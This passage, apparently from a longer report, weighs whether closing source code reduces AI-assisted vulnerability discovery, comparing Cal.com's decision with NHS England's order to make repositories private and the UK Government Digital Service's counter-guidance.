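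The record so far isn't reassuring. VulnCheck's *Cal.com Cal.diy 6.2.0 Stored XSS via BookingPageTagManager Analytics Tracking ID* describes a critical flaw in versions 2.1.1 to 6.2.0 and names no fixed version. The flaw lets a logged-in user plant code in a public booking page, where it runs in every visitor's browser. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9304* (2026) describes a less serious flaw with a public exploit and notes that the vendor didn't respond to an early warning. vuln.today's page on *Cal.diy* warns that users remain at risk from the booking-page leak in the same series of versions until they apply patches themselves.

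The last two reports concern 4.9 versions, which are older than those of January 2026. Later versions may therefore not have the flaws, but the clinic has no announcement to rely on.

A public fix in Cal.diy can also endanger the hosted service if both still contain the same flaw. Even with its code closed, Cal.com still has to install fixes before publishing them, and it now has to coordinate this with a project that accepts changes from anyone.

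### What could Cal.com have done instead?

Several remedies shorten the patch window without closing the whole application's source code. The table shows them applied to the same example. In the first row, two hours pass between publishing the fix and installing it.

| Approach | Hairdresser's window | Clinic's window |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the fix, then install it | 2 hours | 43 days |
| Fix it on a private branch and install it first | 0 | 43 days |
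| Also update self-hosters automatically every night | 0 | Up to 1 day |
| Also wait a week before publishing the source | 0 | 0, unless attackers study the update itself |
| Close the code and leave the clinic with Cal.diy | 0 if Cal.com installs shared fixes first | 43 days after Cal.diy publishes a fix |

**Private security branches** give the hosted service most of the protection that closing its code would give against public fixes revealing flaws. Their main drawback is the extra work. The rclone maintainer received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. He keeps a dozen fixes on separate branches and has to combine them at release, when they may conflict. He considered publishing them immediately to save himself the work. Private fixes also get fewer reviewers, which is why Madhavapeddy made his public early.

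The patched release has to be ready when the branch becomes public. Fixes that are in a project's main code but not yet in a released version have become very easy to find (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Details of a flaw can also leak while a project prepares its release. Willison reports that this happened in October with PHP, the programming language behind WordPress. Wiz Research had reported the flaws on 24 August and planned to disclose them 58 days later, on 21 October, but exploits circulated before the patched release.

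Automatic updates help the clinic most. Google can update Chrome on users' computers, but Madhavapeddy points out that most open-source maintainers don't control the machines that run their software. A faulty overnight update could leave the clinic unable to take bookings in the morning, and an intruder who got into the update system could reach every self-hoster at once. One Hacker News commenter preferred flaws he knew about to the "unbounded risk" of automatic updates. A project could make automatic updates optional and limit them to security fixes.

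**Delayed publication of the source** works only if self-hosters first receive a program they can run. A Hacker News commenter recalled at least one project that released a closed program until users had time to update. Attackers can still compare the old and new programs. Microsoft doesn't publish most of its source code, yet Schneier (2026), discussing its updates, warns that AI is good at working out exploits from patches. Delay probably slows attackers less than the table's zero suggests. Outside defenders also spend time on code that the company has already changed, and people who build the program from source get fixes late.

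A project could give some users the fix early, but someone would have to choose them. Saini, of the industry group OpenUK, describes private schemes in which paying subscribers or approved members receive fixes before the public. Under a paid scheme, a clinic that can't pay stays exposed for longer. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which started in June, offers shared handling of reports and will maintain some projects that nobody else will. OpenUK notes that vendors fund Akrites and that its preference for confidentiality is at odds with open source's practice of working in public.

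According to a reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy also proposes virtual patching, which blocks an attack with a filter in front of the application until the owner installs the real fix. This suits the cohttp flaw because the malicious requests look unusual. It would do little for a missing ownership check, because a request for someone else's booking looks like a request for one's own.

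Closing only the sensitive modules is the milder half of the advice that Rentier Digital attributes to Richelsen, but it is hard to decide which parts are sensitive. Hiding the login and invitation code would have hidden the January sign-up flaw. But the booking flaws were in the ordinary API, and almost any function that loads a customer's record can lack a permission check. A self-hosted copy also needs the hidden modules to work, so Cal.com would have to supply them as closed programs or let self-hosters write replacements. Outside defenders could no longer inspect the code where mistakes do the most damage. Hiding only the rules for spotting suspicious behaviour would cause far fewer problems, because the clinic doesn't need them to run a calendar.

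## The same reasoning in government: NHS England and the Government Digital Service

Two weeks after Cal.com's announcement, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told its staff to make their public code private unless they could justify an exception. Its reason was much like Cal.com's, but it had hundreds of mostly small projects, while Cal.com had one large product. This difference makes NHS England a useful test of Richelsen's advice, which was meant for any open-source application.

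### What NHS England ordered

NHS England gave the order in a guidance note called SDLC-8, issued on 29 April 2026. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the note's rule that, from 11 May, "all source code repositories must be private by default". Teams that wanted to keep a repository public had until 6 May to say so, and an Engineering Board would approve requests only for an "explicit and exceptional need".

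According to the note, public code could reveal design decisions and configuration details that AI models such as Mythos can now analyse on a large scale. NHS England told Digital Health News that it was "temporarily restricting access" to some code while it assessed the new models, but it set no end date.

HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the health service, reported that researchers with access to Mythos had found "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in software the NHS uses and had warned NHS England. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, an assessment published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), say the vulnerability reports came through Project Glasswing. NHS England therefore had Mythos results for its own software, whereas Cal.com had no such results in April.

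Estimates of how many repositories NHS England closed in the first weeks range from nearly 200 to over 850, according to Kimmich and John. The lower figure is more likely, because closing over 850 would have left almost nothing public, and much of the code was still public in November. NHS England's *Open Source Healthcare Statistics* counted 802 public repositories in its three main GitHub accounts in June 2025. The higher figure may count every repository the order covered.

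### Objections and support

Terence Eden, who once headed open technology at NHSX, an earlier NHS technology unit, objected on his blog, shkspr.mobi, that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, research tools, internal tools and web-page designs, and that nothing in them could realistically cause a security incident. A page template, for instance, contains no patient records and doesn't decide who may see them. He also pointed out that the NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app without a security incident. But that was during the pandemic, before AI made it easy to search code for flaws, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

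Eden also argued that the closure came too late because other people already had copies of the code. He had himself arranged for every NHS repository to be backed up. His claim that AI tools are "just as effective against closed-source" software is overstated, since agents usually do somewhat better with the source than without it. The existence of copies is a stronger argument against closing the code, both here and in Cal.com's case.

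Vlad-Stefan Harbuz runs the Software Stewardship Lab, the non-profit that used Mythos to find the flaws and then reported them. He told HSJ that exploiting the flaws could seriously affect NHS services used by the public, but that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". He also said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS". If they were in components that many organisations use, anyone could still find them in the components' own public code, and closing the NHS repositories would at most hide which services used those components.

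Saif Abed, founding partner of a cybersecurity consultancy, supported the order. He told Digital Health News that it was "a sensible temporary step" because the threat was changing so quickly. There is a good case for this view, since NHS England had just learned of severe flaws and could not know how many more there were. It can make a repository public again in minutes, but it can't recover stolen patient records. Closing the code for a few weeks may be worth doing if it does little harm, even if it probably won't help much.

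Abed gave his support but wanted NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat from systems such as Mythos, and to follow it with a funded plan for reducing the risk. In September, Kimmich and John wrote that the closure had come with no published threat model.

### The guidance of 14 May

Three days after the NHS deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the government's online services, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* with the science and technology department. The document doesn't name NHS England, but it rejects closing code by default.

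GDS says that attackers succeed mainly because systems have weaknesses and their owners are slow to fix them. Publishing the source doesn't create those weaknesses. GDS accepts that publishing "can modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may strengthen this effect. It cites "user research" for its view of what drives the risk, but gives no measurement of how much the source helps. If the source advantage is between 1.2 and 2, closing the code stops attackers from finding between 17% and 50% of the flaws they would otherwise find, assuming they have no old copy, and only the low end of that range is modest.

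A department can still close a repository as an exception. The team has to write a short threat model explaining who the attacker is, what the published code would help them do that they couldn't do already, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception must be narrow and time-limited, and someone has to reapprove it periodically. For example, a team might withhold the rules that flag suspicious prescription claims, because a fraudster who read them could stay just under the limits. NHS England's order reversed the burden of proof by making its teams justify keeping code open.

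GDS also sets a minimum standard that a system must meet before its owner can use the exception. The system needs a named owner, a monitored address for vulnerability reports, automatic scanning for flaws and leaked passwords, and agreed deadlines for fixing serious vulnerabilities. If a team can't meet the standard, its leaders should provide the staff or retire the system.

This rule is hard on the weakest teams. GDS says that published code helps attackers most "where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow", yet it does not let those teams close their code. A health service can't switch off its vaccination booking while it recruits engineers, so closing the code might help in the meantime, as long as the recruitment happened.

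GDS warns that private repositories "can create a false sense of security" and make teams feel less urgency about fixing flaws. Under the earlier criterion for closing code, with a source advantage of 1.5, a team that cut its own search for flaws by a third would lose the entire benefit of closing, even if no outsider had ever helped it.

The guidance also argues that closing a repository is hard to undo. Once a repository is private, its code diverges from the public version, and the team has more to check before it can publish again. GDS calls this "a one-way door". It also worries that a general argument about AI would set a precedent, because any department could copy it.

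### Scanning government code

The government has tried the main alternative to closing source code, which is to find the flaws before attackers do. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine public organisations used AI models to scan public government code. In a month they made 407 findings and fixed all the critical ones. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. The AI use cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, and the teams already knew about some of the weaknesses.

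Openness made the work easier because the code had passed checks before publication, so departments could send it to AI companies with little further review. The case study also acknowledges that attackers can exploit this openness.

One of its examples supports closing repositories, though for a different reason from the founders'. A repository for an important digital service ran an automated job when someone posted a certain kind of comment on a proposed code change. The job would run commands that an outsider put in the comment, which could have exposed secret credentials. Closing the repository would have blocked this attack, because outsiders can't normally comment on a private repository. Fixing the job would also have blocked it, and would have protected the repository from insiders too.

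The programme has since grown. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and is spending another £24 million on the work. It has not published how many of the findings were serious.

An outsider's scan of government code provides evidence for both sides. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, describes how Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane used Claude models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies. He found problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft credential in public code for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of the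 inspectorate's SharePoint sites, where staff keep shared documents.

That result makes NHS England's concern about configuration details look more reasonable and Eden's view that most public repositories are harmless look weaker. But Nesbitt-Smith could report the credential only because the code was public. Making the repository private wouldn't have been enough, because anyone who had already copied the credential could have kept using it until the Inspectorate cancelled it.

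### What NHS England has done since

Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, wrote on 23 November that there was no sign of NHS England reversing course. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open and had objected to the closure in May. He reports that at least 152 repositories in four NHS-related organisations have disappeared from public view since the beginning of September, and about a third since May. They include code for primary care, vaccinations and screening, and the analysis behind health statistics.

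These counts come from a public archive of withdrawn government code. It records that a repository has gone but not why, and a team may have moved it or deleted an old project for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)*, List (2026) reports looking through the archive in August and finding mostly "flotsam and jetsam", such as web pages, data analysis and odd bits of server code. That supports Eden's description of what the NHS was hiding, although the archive covers other public bodies too.

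Kimmich and John see the continued closure as a failure of enforcement. NHS England already had open-source policies, and managers set them aside after a worrying briefing. GDS can publish guidance but can't veto a decision like this one, as Eden complained in a later post on shkspr.mobi. Kimmich and John doubt that paperwork would help. The United States required software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices, but withdrew the requirement in January 2026. Kimmich and John would rather have evidence that a computer can check, such as a current list of a program's components.

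They go further than GDS on security, saying there is no evidence that the closures took any meaningful advantage away from attackers. NHS England has published none, but GDS itself accepts that reading the code gives attackers some advantage. Their best argument is that open-weight models catch up within months, so a closure based on what one restricted model can do soon loses its justification. That is a good reason not to wait for the danger to pass, but a weaker reason to reopen the code, because the source is more useful to criminals once they can download such a model.

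Not every department has followed NHS England. In September, five months after Cal.com closed its code, the housing ministry published the code of its system for managing data from Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that houses refugees. The system had been in live use for about a year. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*, admits that working in the open can be "daunting" but says that other organisations can save time and money by reusing the code.

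Other clear cases of closing code because of AI are hard to find. GDS mentions reports of "organisations" restricting their repositories but names none. Kimmich and John expect governments elsewhere to copy NHS England but don't identify one that has. The archive of withdrawn code includes projects from the Met Office, the national weather service, but their removal doesn't show that AI was the reason. Corbridge's firm, Secure Agentics, was only considering the idea in the spring.

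### How the two cases differ

| | Cal.com | NHS England |
|---|---|---|
| Live customer data | The closed code runs the service that holds it | Some repositories support patient services, but many are tools, guidance or analysis |
| Hosted or shared code | Mainly a hosted service | Much of the code is for other organisations to reuse |
| Public duty to publish | None | NHS and government standards require openness by default |
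| Capacity to repair | Its engineers can fix the service for every customer at once | Depends on the team, with doubts about capacity before the closure |

Cal.com has a stronger case than NHS England because its software handles live customer data. An access-control flaw in its code can expose real bookings, whereas a flaw in a script that charts waiting times usually exposes nothing. NHS England could have started by closing the repositories behind patient services and left the rest open.

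Closing the NHS's code does more harm because other people reuse it. A hospital that has built its website on an NHS component needs later fixes to that component, just as Cal.diy's users need fixes from Cal.com. One reader of Eden's blog had found an NHS module for running Next.js sites "quite helpful". Closing the code cuts off updates for people like this reader, a loss that NHS England doesn't bear itself.

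The duty to publish doesn't affect how many flaws an attacker finds, but it gives public bodies a reason to keep their code open that Cal.com didn't have. The public has paid for the code, and if one health body can't see another's work, it may pay to build the same thing again.

Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* quoted a source in December 2025 who said that NHS England had taken the pages down over security concerns and because it didn't think it could maintain open-source software. NHS England called the removal a routine clean-up. If the source was right, the organisation was already struggling to maintain its code, and making the code private would not provide the engineers it needed to do so.

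On the other hand, NHS England may have had few outside defenders to lose. The 445 repositories in the NHS Digital account had 1,076 stars in total in June 2025, or about 2.4 each, while Cal.com's single project had over 40,000. Stars are a poor measure of security work, and Harbuz's group did find serious flaws. But being open does little for a repository's security if no outsiders review it.

Archived copies of the code weaken NHS England's case more than Cal.com's. If attackers can still find 90% of a service's flaws in archived code, and the source advantage is 1.5, closing the code prevents about 3% of their discoveries. The figure for Cal.com is 17% if half of its flaws are still in public code. Cal.com can raise that figure by rewriting its product, but a small NHS tool that nobody updates will stay the same as its archived copy.

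The comparison supports only the weakest of the founders' conclusions, that a company may lower its own risk for a time by closing its code if it runs its own hosted service, keeps changing the code and can fix it quickly. It does not support Richelsen's advice to close every open-source application. Applying that advice across NHS England hid a large amount of code that was harmless or already copied, and disadvantaged people who had been using it.

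Cal.com might qualify for an exception under the GDS rules. It could name the attacker as a criminal with an AI agent and say that the source code would help the agent find missing permission checks. The sign-up flaw of January 2026 is a realistic path to harm. Cal.com would have more trouble with the time limit, because it has set no date for reviewing its decision. NHS England has not set one either.
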